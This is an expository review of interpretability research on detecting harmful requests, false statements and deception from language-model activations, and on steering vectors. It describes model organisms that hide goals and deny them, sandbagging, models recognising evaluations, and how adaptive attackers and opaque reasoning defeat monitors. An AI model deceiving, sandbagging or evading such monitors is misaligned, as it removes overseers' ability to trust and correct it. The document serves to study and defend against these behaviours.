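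Kantamneni and colleagues also tested the probes on shifted examples for eight tasks, including translated prompts and prompts in which cartoon characters replaced historical figures. The linear probes generally transferred better. In one task, an SAE feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 in French. The researchers found the cause by translating the phrase into 15 languages. The feature was most active on the English version and inactive on the French. A label such as "mentions of living rooms" fits everything the feature does in English, so someone relying on that label would have no reason to expect the failure in French.

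*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* calls the new results "substantially more negative" than those the same researchers had published a few months earlier. Such comparisons depend heavily on the baseline. In most of the study, every probe used only the last token of a text, and SAE probes won on 2.2% of tasks. They won on 19.6% when they could use each feature's highest value anywhere in the text, but on only 8.7% once the ordinary probes could also combine information from several tokens.

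Dense probes don't always transfer well either. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Gemma 2's activations to detect whether a question can be answered from the information supplied with it. They trained the probes on one set of passages and questions, then tested them on four others. One of these contained problems with equations, such as finding n × t when the prompt gives no value for t. Another contained questions about people's ages, and only some of the people were famous.

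On familiar questions, the dense probe was about 90% accurate and the best single features about 80%. On new sets of questions, accuracy varied widely for both. Several features and the dense probe did well on equations, and a few features matched the probe on a set that resembled the training questions. The features did badly on a set of yes-or-no questions, and the dense probe did badly on questions about people. Combining more features improved accuracy on familiar questions but did not beat the best single feature on new ones.

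Heindrich and colleagues also found that, at an earlier layer, the SAE had good features for three of the new sets, but training on the original questions had selected different ones. This is more encouraging for SAEs than the DeepMind result, because it suggests that useful features may exist even when a sparse probe fails. However, the researchers needed labelled examples from the new sets to find these features, and anyone who has such examples can also train a dense probe on them.

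### Is this a test of understanding?

An algorithm chose the features for these sparse probes by how well they separated the training examples, so no one had to interpret them. Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, raised a similar objection to the DeepMind study in an online exchange with two of its co-authors, Neel Nanda and Arthur Conmy. Marks thought the study tested whether a classifier generalises better when it depends on a small set of reasonable concepts. That hypothesis could be false even if an SAE decomposed a model's activations perfectly. Marks considered the experiment valuable but saw no strong reason to expect interpretability to help in that setting.

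Marks also argued that a probe should count as a non-interpretability baseline if researchers use it only as a classifier and never examine its direction. By that standard, the dense probe's success is not evidence for interpretability. It does suggest that interpretability is less necessary than its supporters had thought, as Marks accepted. For a fair test, Marks proposed letting a person read the feature descriptions and decide which features the classifier may use.

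Nanda replied to Marks that if researchers want to justify SAEs on practical grounds, SAEs should be useful for tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. A result slightly below the linear probe's would have been acceptable, but Nanda took the size of the gap as a sign that the SAE had not found the right concepts. The experiment was only one reason the team gave SAE research a lower priority. Other attempts to use SAEs had failed, technical problems were accumulating, and the few successes seemed contrived or were limited to discovering things. Nanda thought that if SAEs were a large advance, good uses for them should not be so hard to find.

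Both arguments seem right. Nanda's is a reason not to build detectors for these tasks out of current SAEs, while Marks's proposed test is more relevant to whether understanding improves reliability. Kantamneni and colleagues ran a small version of that test. They took eight-feature probes for three of the tasks that had transferred badly and asked a language model, OpenAI's o1, to rank the features by relevance from their written descriptions, after telling it what kind of shift to expect. Keeping only the top-ranked feature raised the AUC on shifted examples by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, while the third task appeared to need all eight. These gains are much smaller than the losses caused by the shifts. The descriptions were also machine-written, and the "living room" feature shows that a description can sound accurate and still mislead.

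A commenter on the DeepMind post raised another problem with the test. The model's concept of harm may differ from the benchmark's in some cases. A feature that captured the model's concept exactly would then misclassify a few of the benchmark's examples, while a dense probe could learn the benchmark's definition from the labels. The commenter suggested testing whether the features predict the model's behavior, such as whether it refuses a request. That test would be closer to the purpose of interpretability, but a company that wants to catch harmful requests needs a detector that follows the company's definition of harm.

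Marks expects interpretability to be most valuable where no available data separates what developers want to detect from something else. For example, an AI system might report what it takes to be true or what it expects a person to believe. If these agree throughout the training data, labels can't distinguish them. This is the same problem as with the "doctor" or "male" neuron. Marks and colleagues had earlier removed a known spurious cue from a classifier by choosing SAE features by hand. Another participant doubted that the problem would be common in practice, since developers could put the same effort into collecting better data instead.

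Some evidence suggests that interpretation can help detect harmful text before anyone has collected labelled examples. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (November 2026), Shone and Dunlap built detectors from single neurons in open models without training them on labelled examples. An AI agent or a simple search chose the neurons by looking at the text that activated each neuron, an automatic description of the neuron, and its effect on the model's output. These detectors generally worked better than searching for keywords or for similar text, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labels.

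### Finding faults in the training data

The DeepMind team did find one use for SAE features, which was spotting a flaw in its data. Among the features that best separated harmful requests from harmless ones, one seemed to respond to question marks. The harmful examples were all instructions and only the harmless ones included questions, so a probe could have scored well on familiar data by treating anything without a question mark as harmful. The team also found other formatting differences, such as texts that ended in brackets, and removed them before the main experiment.

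The dense probe also benefited from this cleaning, so its AUC of 0.999 depended partly on what the SAE had revealed. Smith and colleagues acknowledge this and say they might never have noticed the question marks with linear probes alone. Interpretation clearly made the detector more reliable here, because a person read a feature, recognised it as a spurious cue and corrected the data. Since the fault was in the data and not in Gemma, features from one model can also help researchers clean data for a probe on another.

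Simpler methods may find the same faults, however. Kantamneni and colleagues noticed an SAE feature that distinguished human texts from ChatGPT texts in a dataset with an AUC of 0.82 but responded mainly to punctuation. The ChatGPT texts were more likely to end in a full stop, and the human ones in a space. The researchers later ran an ordinary linear probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and found that it was also most active on punctuation, so the probe would have led them to the same conclusion. The SAE still has a practical advantage, because it separates a probe's cues into several features that someone can inspect one at a time.

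Kantamneni and colleagues also used a feature to find wrong labels in a standard collection of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. The feature seemed to be active on ungrammatical text but often didn't match the labels. Many of the sentences where the two differed really were ungrammatical, and the majority answer from three language models differed from the label in 25% of 1,000 examples. The ordinary linear probe could also find mislabelled sentences. The feature was much more accurate than the probe on the mislabelled examples, but the two were about equally accurate overall when scored against the corrected labels, so the feature must have been less accurate on the correctly labelled sentences.

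### From short prompts to very long ones

A detector in use needs a score threshold for raising an alarm. AUC doesn't test that threshold, and new inputs can move every score up or down together. Google faced this problem when it built probes to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes that work, which guided the probes Google now runs on public versions of Gemini. The task is difficult because legitimate requests can look similar, such as when a student asks how a famous breach happened or a programmer wants code checked for weaknesses.

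The researchers trained most of the probes only on short prompts, because training on very long ones is expensive. They then tested these probes on prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens and were mostly code. That length was out of distribution for the probes, but Google had built Gemini to accept inputs that long.

The simplest design applies a linear probe to each of the n tokens and averages their scores:

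score = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

Suppose the probe raises an alarm when the average of its token scores is above zero. One clearly harmful token scores 10, and every other token scores −1. In a prompt of 10 tokens, the average is (10 − 9)/10 = 0.1, so the probe raises the alarm. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the average is (10 − 999)/1,000 = −0.989, almost the same as the −1 of a harmless prompt, because the other tokens dilute the harmful token's score. A real harmful request takes up more than one token, but it is still a tiny part of a prompt with 900,000 tokens.

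An attention probe reduces the dilution by learning to give some tokens more weight, much as an attention head does. If the harmful token has 200 times the weight of any other, the score for the 1,000-token prompt becomes

(200 × 10 − 999) / (200 + 999) ≈ 0.83,

and the probe raises the alarm. With 900,000 tokens, the same calculation gives −0.998. The attention probe has the same weakness as the simple average and only runs into it later.

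Taking the maximum token score solves the problem, because the maximum is 10 however long the prompt is. But every extra token adds another chance of a false alarm. Suppose one harmless token in 100,000 gets a high score by mistake, independently of the others. A harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens then has about a 1% chance of raising an alarm, and a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens is almost certain to raise one.

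Kramár and colleagues dealt with both problems by computing an attention-weighted average within each run of ten neighbouring tokens and taking the highest average. In the example, a run containing the harmful token scores (200 × 10 − 9)/209 ≈ 9.5, whatever the length of the prompt. A harmless token that scores 10 by accident but has ordinary weight gives its run a score of (10 − 9)/10 = 0.1, so a threshold of 5 would separate the two.

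The table gives error rates for several of the detectors. The researchers trained every probe only on short prompts, except for the one trained on long prompts. They also set the thresholds on short prompts.

| Detector | Short attacks missed | Very long attacks missed | False alarms on very long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
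| Attention probe, switched to maximum after training | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Highest ten-token average | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with written instructions | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The first two probes caught most of the short attacks but missed nearly all the long ones. A probe that used the maximum instead caught every long attack but flagged 44% of harmless long prompts, and another version based on the maximum flagged 82%. Probes that used ten-token averages did almost as well as probes trained on long prompts, which were 22 times as expensive to train.

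To design this remedy, the researchers needed to understand how a probe combines scores, but not what its directions mean or whether Gemini uses them. An automated search did about as well. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, started from the attention probe and produced a design that missed 4.8% of long attacks and falsely flagged 1.7% of harmless long prompts.

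### Shifts that the new design did not solve

A better way of combining tokens helps a probe handle longer prompts, but not every other change in their content. Kramár and colleagues therefore added multi-turn conversations and harmless questions about security to the training data, and concluded that broad generalisation needs varied data as well as a suitable design. The probe they selected still missed 26% of attacks in multi-turn conversations. It missed 2.4% of attacks with publicly known disguises, compared with 70% for the simple linear probe, but it missed 42% of attacks that a language model had rewritten specially for the test. They say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

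No detector was best on every kind of shift. This differs from the near-perfect transfer in the DeepMind study of harmful intent, although the probes, models and definitions of harm were also different. The researchers knew about the problem with long prompts when they designed the new probes, so the results are good evidence that they solved it, but weaker evidence about shifts that nobody has thought to test.

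The selected probe also flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts, which matters because attacks are rare. If 100 requests in a million were attacks of the kind in the short test set, the probe would catch about 91 and also flag about 7,000 harmless requests. Google can't reasonably block everyone whose request it flags.

One solution is to use a language model when the probe's score is inconclusive. Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂. The system treats a request as harmless if the probe's score is at or below τ₁ and as an attack if it is at or above τ₂. A language model with written instructions classifies the requests in between. It reads the text itself, and its general training may help it with requests unlike the probe's training data. But it isn't reliably robust either, since the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite missed 55% of the very long attacks.

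The researchers compared whole systems using a weighted error rate that counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack. Gemini 2.5 Flash alone had an error of 2.04%, and the selected probe had 2.64% at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost. In the paper's main results, both Flash and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro have lower weighted errors than any probe, although parts of the paper describe the best probes as better than the language models. When the probe passed about 8% of requests to Flash, the combined error was lower than for either alone. One such combination cost roughly a fiftieth as much as running Flash on everything. The margins of error overlap for most of these systems, so the cost saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

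The language model is also a fair baseline, since trying eight other sets of instructions did not significantly improve its performance. Access to a model's internals was useful here because reading activations made the combined system cheaper to run and possibly more accurate. But as with the dense probe for Gemma, this benefit came from labelled data and careful testing, and did not require anyone to explain what the model represents.

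### Turning activations into text

A probe can detect only the condition that its labels define, so detecting something unexpected requires a more open-ended output. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool, developed at Anthropic, that describes an activation in ordinary language. Anthropic's account for general readers, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), explains that the company learned a great deal from earlier tools such as SAEs, but that their output was still complex and needed interpretation.

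The tool consists of two language models that start as copies of the model under study. The first receives an activation and writes a description of it. The second receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. The researchers train both together by reinforcement learning, rewarding them when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. As with an SAE, no one has to supply labels or name a concept beforehand, but the output is text instead of a list of active features.

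This training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or easy to understand. A description could help the second model rebuild the activation and still mislead a human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions still became more informative during training on three Claude models. For example, they could reveal a user's occupation when the conversation only implied it.

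Anthropic used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. In some tests, the descriptions indicated that the model had recognised that it was being evaluated, although it had not said so in its output. Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence about ordinary use if the model has recognised the test. The researchers present these findings as case studies and checked them with other methods. They also had AI agents use the tool to work out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. These agents did better than agents with baseline tools, and sometimes succeeded without seeing the data that had made the model misbehave.

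This evidence supports interpretation more than the SAE results do, since the agents worked from readable descriptions and the comparison included baselines. But finding a fault during an audit, with time to confirm each suspicion, is easier than judging every conversation as it happens. A monitor also has to keep working on conversations unlike those the researchers used to train and check it.

Anthropic wants monitors based on activations partly because models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If this trend continues, the natural baseline for these monitors, a language model that reads only the conversation, will miss more. Anthropic now monitors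 models in use with systems built on tools that translate activations into text, but its interpretability team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

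## Detecting false and deceptive statements on unfamiliar text

A monitor that reads activations would be most useful when a model's output looks normal but is false, and the model has information that contradicts it. By 2023, several research groups had reported that a linear probe can distinguish true sentences from false ones using a language model's activations. The strongest version of this claim is that a single direction in the activations identifies every statement the model represents as true, whatever the subject. If so, a probe for that direction trained on simple facts should also work on very different text.

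### Looking for a truth direction

To look for such a direction, a researcher runs sentences such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan" through the model and records the activation h at the last token. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, used two kinds of linear probe. The simpler one subtracts the average activation of the false sentences from that of the true ones:

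θ = average h (true) − average h (false).

The other is logistic regression, which chooses θ to maximise the sum over all sentences of

y log σ(θ·h) + (1 − y) log(1 − σ(θ·h)),

where y is 1 for a true sentence and 0 for a false one, and σ turns a score into a probability. Both probes call a new sentence true if θ·h is at least zero. The points where θ·h equals zero form a hyperplane, which divides the space of activations as a line divides a sheet of paper.

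Liu and colleagues first trained probes for Llama 2 7B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and tested them on eight other datasets. They then trained new probes on 41 datasets, covering tasks different from those in the eight test sets. As baselines, they asked the model whether each answer was correct, and they also fine-tuned the whole model to judge answers. These are the accuracies, where guessing gives 50%:

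| Method | Trained and tested on TruthfulQA | Trained on TruthfulQA, tested on eight others | Trained on 41 datasets, tested on the same eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression probe | 82.3% | 54.4% | 69.2% |
| Difference-of-averages probe | 77.1% | 50.7% | 70.5% |
| Asking the model | 63.0% | 63.3% | 64.8% |
| Fine-tuning the model | 79.5% | 56.5% | 77.7% |

On TruthfulQA, the logistic regression probe was 19 points more accurate than asking the model, but on the other datasets it was 9 points less accurate. Fine-tuning failed in the same way, so the problem was at least partly due to training on one narrow dataset. Training on more varied data raised the probes' accuracy by 15 to 20 points. The number of examples mattered much less, since ten from each dataset worked about as well as 800.

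Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that a universal truth direction may exist. But the probes beat the better baseline by only about 6 points here and 1 point on a larger Llama model, compared with 13 points on Mistral 7B. Fine-tuning also did better than the probes once it had varied data. The labels record whether an answer is correct, and a small model can represent false answers as true, so even a probe that read those representations perfectly would make mistakes.

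Adding the word "not" to sentences can make a probe fail. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on sentences without "not" are nearly perfect on such sentences from the fourth layer on. But at layers 4 to 10 their AUC on negated sentences is close to 0, so they rank false sentences above true ones. A direction that represented whether two things go together would behave this way, because "Paris is not in France" names a matching pair but is false. The same kind of probe handles negation well in the middle layers, but accuracy on familiar sentences wouldn't show which layer to choose.

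### Making statements less familiar

The new sentences in those experiments were out of distribution for the probe, whereas Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, studied what happens when sentences are out of distribution for the model. They took true and false statements from four datasets and altered the wording while trying to keep the meaning. They added one to five typing errors, or inserted stray punctuation at rates from one mark every 25 characters to one every 5. They also rearranged sentences to sound like Yoda in *Star Wars*, translated them into French and Spanish, and negated them, which reverses the label.

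To measure how unfamiliar the results were, the researchers used perplexity. For a statement of N tokens u₁, …, u_N, it is

PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(uᵢ | earlier tokens)),

where P is the probability that the model gives to each token. If every token gets a probability of 1/10, the perplexity is 10. If typing errors reduce the probabilities to 1/50, it rises to 50.

On simple facts, three methods using Llama 3.1 8B started with AUCs of at least 0.96: a linear probe, a non-linear probe, and a method that asks the model whether the statement is correct and compares the probabilities of the two answers. All three got worse as perplexity rose. Haller and colleagues fitted a straight line to AUC against average perplexity and report slopes of −0.43 for the linear probe, −0.46 for the non-linear probe and −0.64 for the model's own judgement. (The paper's tables swap the first two figures.) They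 describe the slopes as standardised, but some of their slopes are far below −1, which is impossible if both quantities are measured in standard deviations. The slopes are therefore better for comparing methods than for estimating how much AUC was lost.

The decline may be because the probe misses information that is still in the activations. It may also be because the model's knowledge is shallow, so that the model no longer distinguishes true statements from false ones when the wording is odd. A better probe can solve only the first problem.

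The main control trained new probes on each altered version of the statements, so the altered text was unfamiliar to the model but not to the probe. The AUC still fell, except on negated statements, where the retrained probes did as well as on the originals. The reversals that other researchers had found with negation therefore came from the trained probes, not the model.

Another possibility was that the model had never known the facts. Haller and colleagues therefore repeated the test on MMLU exam questions that Llama had answered correctly in their original wording. The AUCs were higher, but they fell at least as steeply (a slope of −0.67, compared with −0.53 for all the questions). The researchers also checked perplexity against the public training data of another model, OLMo, by counting how often six-token sequences from each statement occurred there. Statements with higher perplexity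 contained rarer sequences, and the probes also did worse on statements with rarer sequences.

Haller and colleagues conclude that the models' knowledge is shallow, but for Llama 3.1 70B the probes may partly explain the result. On simple facts, the slopes were −1.53 and −0.98 for the two probes but only −0.37 for the model's own judgement, and the other three datasets show the same pattern. The 70B model could evidently still use knowledge that the probes could no longer detect, possibly because the probes used only the last token of each statement, at a layer chosen on the original wording.

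Perplexity doesn't fully explain the declines either. Translation barely changed perplexity but reduced the AUC more than the other alterations would suggest, perhaps partly because machine translation makes mistakes. Gemma 3 4B hardly declined on simple facts (−0.07). Topics with more familiar wording weren't consistently more robust, and some of the steepest declines were in history, where the questions are unusually long.

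### A falsehood need not be a lie

A detector of false statements doesn't necessarily detect lies. On a common definition, a model lies when it states something it believes to be false. "Believes" is shorthand here, and researchers usually infer a belief from what the model says when it has no incentive to say anything else. Suppose someone asks for the capital of Australia, which is Canberra:

| The model believes | The model says | False? | Lie? |
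|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | Canberra | no | no |
| Canberra | Sydney | yes | yes |
| Sydney | Sydney | yes | no |
| Sydney | Canberra | no | yes |

The training data for probes trained on well-known facts covers only the first two rows, where the labels "false" and "lie" agree. The data therefore can't determine which of the two a probe learns.

Deception is even harder to label. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) focus mainly on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to give someone a false belief to achieve a goal. They argue that researchers don't have enough examples they can label confidently. One benchmark asks a model to play a Secret Service agent after a security breach that nobody else knows about. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that all was well, while describing its own posture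 and tone of voice. The benchmark counts that as dishonest, but the model may have been writing fiction.

A prompt may also change what a model believes. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model, it kept claiming to be Qwen when questioned, and they think it may have been sincere. In another test, a user asked for a one-letter answer to a question about viruses and said that a correct answer would help build a bioweapon. Google's Gemma 3 often gave a wrong letter but then explained that it had done so on purpose, so it didn't seem to be trying to deceive the user.

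Researchers can therefore give opposite labels to nearly the same behaviour. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) built a dataset in which the user tells the model to pretend to be dishonest, and true statements count as lies because they go against what the user expects. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had models play characters such as a flat-earther, and counted a false statement as a lie even when it suited the character. They reason that the user is exposed to the same false claim either way. A probe that tracked the truth perfectly would have an AUC of 0 under the first convention and 1 under the second.

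### One probe or several?

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, studied probes trained on pairs of instructions. The model receives the same factual statement after an instruction to be honest and after an instruction to be deceptive, and the probe learns to tell the two runs apart. The last five tokens are left out so that the probe can't rely on whether the statement is true. Among 2,000 such probes for Gemma 2 9B, the choice of instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the choice of facts for only 2.5%.

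The researchers then wrote instructions for 16 kinds of deception, such as bluffing, evasion and concealment, and tested the probes on ten datasets. The average AUC was 0.689 with the standard instructions and 0.721 with the best single probe. Picking the best specialised probe for each dataset raised it to 0.797.

A single probe gains so little because different instructions work best on different datasets. On a dataset where models deny known facts, instructions about lying under pressure raised the AUC from 0.374, which is worse than guessing, to 0.697. Instructions about concealment worked best for sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). In one example, the standard probe flagged a truthful answer from a model playing a Boeing spokesperson. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe classifies honesty as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

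The 0.108 gain is an upper limit, because the researchers chose the best probe for each dataset by its score on the test data. To see how much of the gain was luck, they chose the best probe on half of each dataset and tested it on the other half. It came first again 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. They also generated examples of each of the 16 kinds of deception. The probe meant for each kind beat the standard probe in 12 cases but was among the best three in only 8. Knowing the kind of deception in advance therefore helps, but less reliably than the average gain suggests. The single probe may also have been at a disadvantage, because the researchers selected it using examples from only three of the ten datasets.

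A general direction can exist even when probes transfer poorly. Using Llama 3.3 70B, Ying and colleagues found that probes trained on definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction or ethics worked well on one another's statements. These probes failed, with AUCs of about 0.55, on the dataset with the dishonest instruction and on sycophantic lies, where a model abandons its own answer to agree with the user. But a single linear probe trained on all the kinds together did well on every one. This shows that a shared direction exists, but not that the probe would recognise a new kind, because it had seen examples of every kind tested. The model also may not use the shared direction. Pushing activations along it slightly worsened the model's answers, whereas pushing them along directions specific to one kind of truth improved them.

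### Choosing directions by what they seem to mean

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, asked whether a probe trained on one type of deception could find the parts of the activation that matter for other types. They trained on role-played deception in Llama 3.1 8B and tested on other kinds, including sandbagging and false reports about insider trading. They described each activation by its position along 100 principal components, the directions in which the training activations vary most.

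A search that used labelled test examples found that 8 to 15 of these components were enough for good transfer. A second method chose components without any test examples. For each component, a language model read the training texts at the two extremes, described how they differed, and rated how likely that difference was to carry over to other situations. The new probe's input was the 19 components that received the highest rating twice.

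| Probe | Insider-trading reports (AUC) | Sandbagging (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play data, whole activation | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Role-play data, 19 components chosen by description | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Role-play data, components chosen with test labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Trained on the test kind itself | 0.936 | 0.869 |

Using the descriptions closed 78% of the gap between the first and third rows for insider trading, and 25% for sandbagging. Using the 19 components with the largest variance did much worse, so the improvement didn't come just from having fewer inputs. On a third dataset, the original probe already did so well that the comparison was uninformative.

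This changes what one might conclude from Natarajan's results. A probe can fail on a new kind of deception because it gives weight to the wrong directions, and someone may be able to correct that without collecting examples of the new kind. The method also resembles the test Marks proposed for SAE features, in which a reader uses descriptions of the features to decide which ones a classifier may use. The gain on insider trading is much larger than the 0.05 or less that Kantamneni and colleagues got by having a language model rank features. But only five components were useful for more than one test dataset, which fits the view that deception takes several forms. Yoo and Skapars used one model and one training dataset, and they didn't intervene on the components to check the descriptions.

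Another way to improve a probe is to identify the spurious cue it has learned. von Klinski and colleagues suspected that many lie detectors respond to whether the model is following instructions. To test this, they used questions such as "What is 7 + 6?" and asked for the answer in square brackets. The correct answer appeared as "(13)", which breaks the instruction, and the wrong one as "[11]", which follows it. On Llama 3.3 70B, all but one of the earlier probes had AUCs below 0.4, and the exception scored 0 on another test.

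The researchers then trained a linear probe on simple facts, adding questions that the model had been told to answer wrongly, so that answering truthfully meant disobeying. When true and false answers both followed the same character prompt, this probe had an AUC of 0.976, compared with 0.901 for the best earlier one. Explaining a failure led directly to a better detector, although the explanation was more about the probe and its training data than about the model. The explanation was also incomplete, because on Gemma 4 one of the earlier probes passed all three tests for spurious cues almost perfectly but scored only 0.171 on the characters' answers, so it must have relied on some other cue.

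### Lies that nobody asked for

A prompt had requested or encouraged most of these lies. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports on a detector that separated instructed lies from truthful answers almost perfectly. At its usual threshold, the detector flagged only 9% of spontaneous lies from an 8-billion-parameter model and 2% from a 70-billion-parameter one. The researchers note that the missed lies were subtle.

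Developers also worry about lies that a model has learned in training. Researchers study these by training a model to have a secret and deny it, but the model may learn only to recite the denial. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found little evidence that existing test models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. One model meant to believe that the user was a woman still assumed the user was a man 23% of the time on other tasks.

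They therefore trained 13 models whose written reasoning states the secret, and checked some of them on tasks that depend on it indirectly, such as translating a sentence into French, where the grammar reveals the speaker's gender. On prompted lies, two activation probes and a classifier based on output probabilities had median balanced accuracies (the average of the accuracy on lies and on honest answers) of 0.81 to 0.85. On the trained-in lies, the medians fell to between 0.50 and 0.65. The AUCs, which don't depend on a threshold, fell less, to between 0.62 and 0.75, so the thresholds for flagging a lie were part of the problem. A language model that read the reasoning scored 0.82, but the researchers had selected lies that were visible in that reasoning.

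A much larger and more varied training set seems to help. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) assembled 163,016 transcripts, half of which contain a lie. Nearly all the lies contradict something earlier in the conversation or a well-known fact, so the labels don't depend on which model is being tested. They then tested probes trained on this data on lies that no reader could identify from the text, such as when two models give the same denial of having a hidden goal but only one of them has it. They used eight models with hidden goals, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues, and their most flexible probe had AUCs between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight. The two studies used different methods, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the data.

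The probe was no better overall than a baseline that doesn't use activations (median AUC 0.908 versus 0.913). For the baseline, the researchers asked the model after each denial whether it had responded truthfully, then compared the probabilities of "no" and "yes". The probes did have an advantage elsewhere, including in detecting sabotage by AI agents, where they outperformed monitors that read only the agents' actions.

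One of the eight models steered business customers towards a fictional cloud provider and denied having that goal. The probe detected these denials almost perfectly. With free-tier customers, the model behaved normally and gave the same denial, but the probe flagged only 2% of those denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't believe it has the goal when serving free-tier customers. An auditor who questioned it only as a free-tier customer could therefore fail to detect the goal, even if the probe was working correctly.

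## Steering a language model by adding a direction to its activations

Steering changes a model's activations as it runs so that it gives a different answer, whereas a detector can only flag a false or sycophantic one. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, explains that steering might suit unfamiliar inputs because an intervention on the representation itself could carry over to new contexts better than one that treats the model as a black box. For example, if a model represents agreement with the user in the same way in chats about medicine and about tax, the same steering direction should reduce sycophancy in both.

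### Making and applying the vector

One widely used method, contrastive activation addition, starts from multiple-choice questions with two answers, one that shows a trait and one that shows its opposite. Suppose the trait is agreeing with a user who is wrong. The researcher runs the model on each question twice, once with the agreeing answer filled in and once with the correcting one, and records the activation at the answer letter in a chosen layer. With N questions, the steering vector is

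v = (1/N) × Σ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻)

where hᵢ⁺ is the activation for question i with the trait and hᵢ⁻ is the activation without it. Both runs contain the same question, so most of what the question itself contributes cancels out. Liu and colleagues used the same calculation for one of their truth probes, but here the researcher adds the result to the model's activations instead of using it to read them. At each token where the researcher steers, the activation h becomes

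h_new = h + m v.

The number m sets the strength of the push, and a negative m pushes away from the trait.

Take activations of just two numbers, and suppose the model agrees with the user whenever the first number is above 2.5. One question gives (4, 1) with the agreeing answer and (2, 0) with the correcting one, a difference of (2, 1). Another gives (3, 2) and (1, 3), a difference of (2, −1). The average difference is v = (2, 0). The researcher then steers away from agreement on two new inputs:

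| | No steering | m = −1 | m = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First input | (4, 2), agrees | (2, 2), corrects | (0, 2), corrects |
| Second input | (5, 1), agrees | (3, 1), still agrees | (1, 1), corrects |

With m = −1, the push takes the first input across the boundary but not the second, which started further away. Doubling the strength corrects both but leaves the first input at 0, lower than in any of the examples. Later layers may not handle such an activation normally, and strong steering is known to make a model's text worse.

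The push doesn't make the model more agreeable on either input here, because a lower first number always means less agreement in this model. If later layers used that number differently in some contexts, the same push could make the model more agreeable in those contexts.

### Why the effect varies

According to Braun, Tan and colleagues found in 2024 that steering vectors often had the intended effect on average but had little effect on some inputs and the opposite effect on others. How well steering worked depended heavily on the trait, and some traits hardly changed. A vector made with one kind of prompt could also fail when the prompt changed. The variation between inputs is a more basic problem than this failure to transfer, because it appeared even on questions like those used to make the vector.

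Braun looked for signs in the activations that would predict which traits can be steered reliably. The study used Llama 2 7B Chat, a small model that Meta released in 2023, and 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Earlier work had shown that steering this model worked well on some of these sets and badly on others.

The first sign is how well the individual differences agree with one another. Braun measures this with the cosine similarity between each difference dᵢ = hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻ and the steering vector,

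cos(dᵢ, v) = (dᵢ · v) / (‖dᵢ‖ ‖v‖),

which is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In the example above, both differences have a cosine of 0.89 with v. If they had been (2, 6) and (2, −6), their average would still be (2, 0), but the cosines would be only 0.32. The steering vector would be identical in the two cases, although in the second it describes neither question well. Braun found that steering was more reliable for traits with higher cosines.

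The second sign is how far apart the two groups of activations are along the steering direction, relative to the spread within each group. In the example, the agreeing answers have first numbers of 4 and 3, and the correcting ones have 2 and 1, so the averages are 2 apart, or four times the standard deviation within each group. If the agreeing answers had been at 6 and 1 and the correcting ones at 4 and −1, v would still be (2, 0), but the groups would overlap and their averages would be only 0.8 standard deviations apart. Steering was also more reliable for traits whose groups were better separated.

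Both measures use data that a researcher already has after making the vector, so they can help identify traits that are poor candidates for steering before anyone tries it. But they apply to the trait as a whole and don't show which inputs steering will fail on. A researcher with some spare questions could also just steer the model on those and count the failures.

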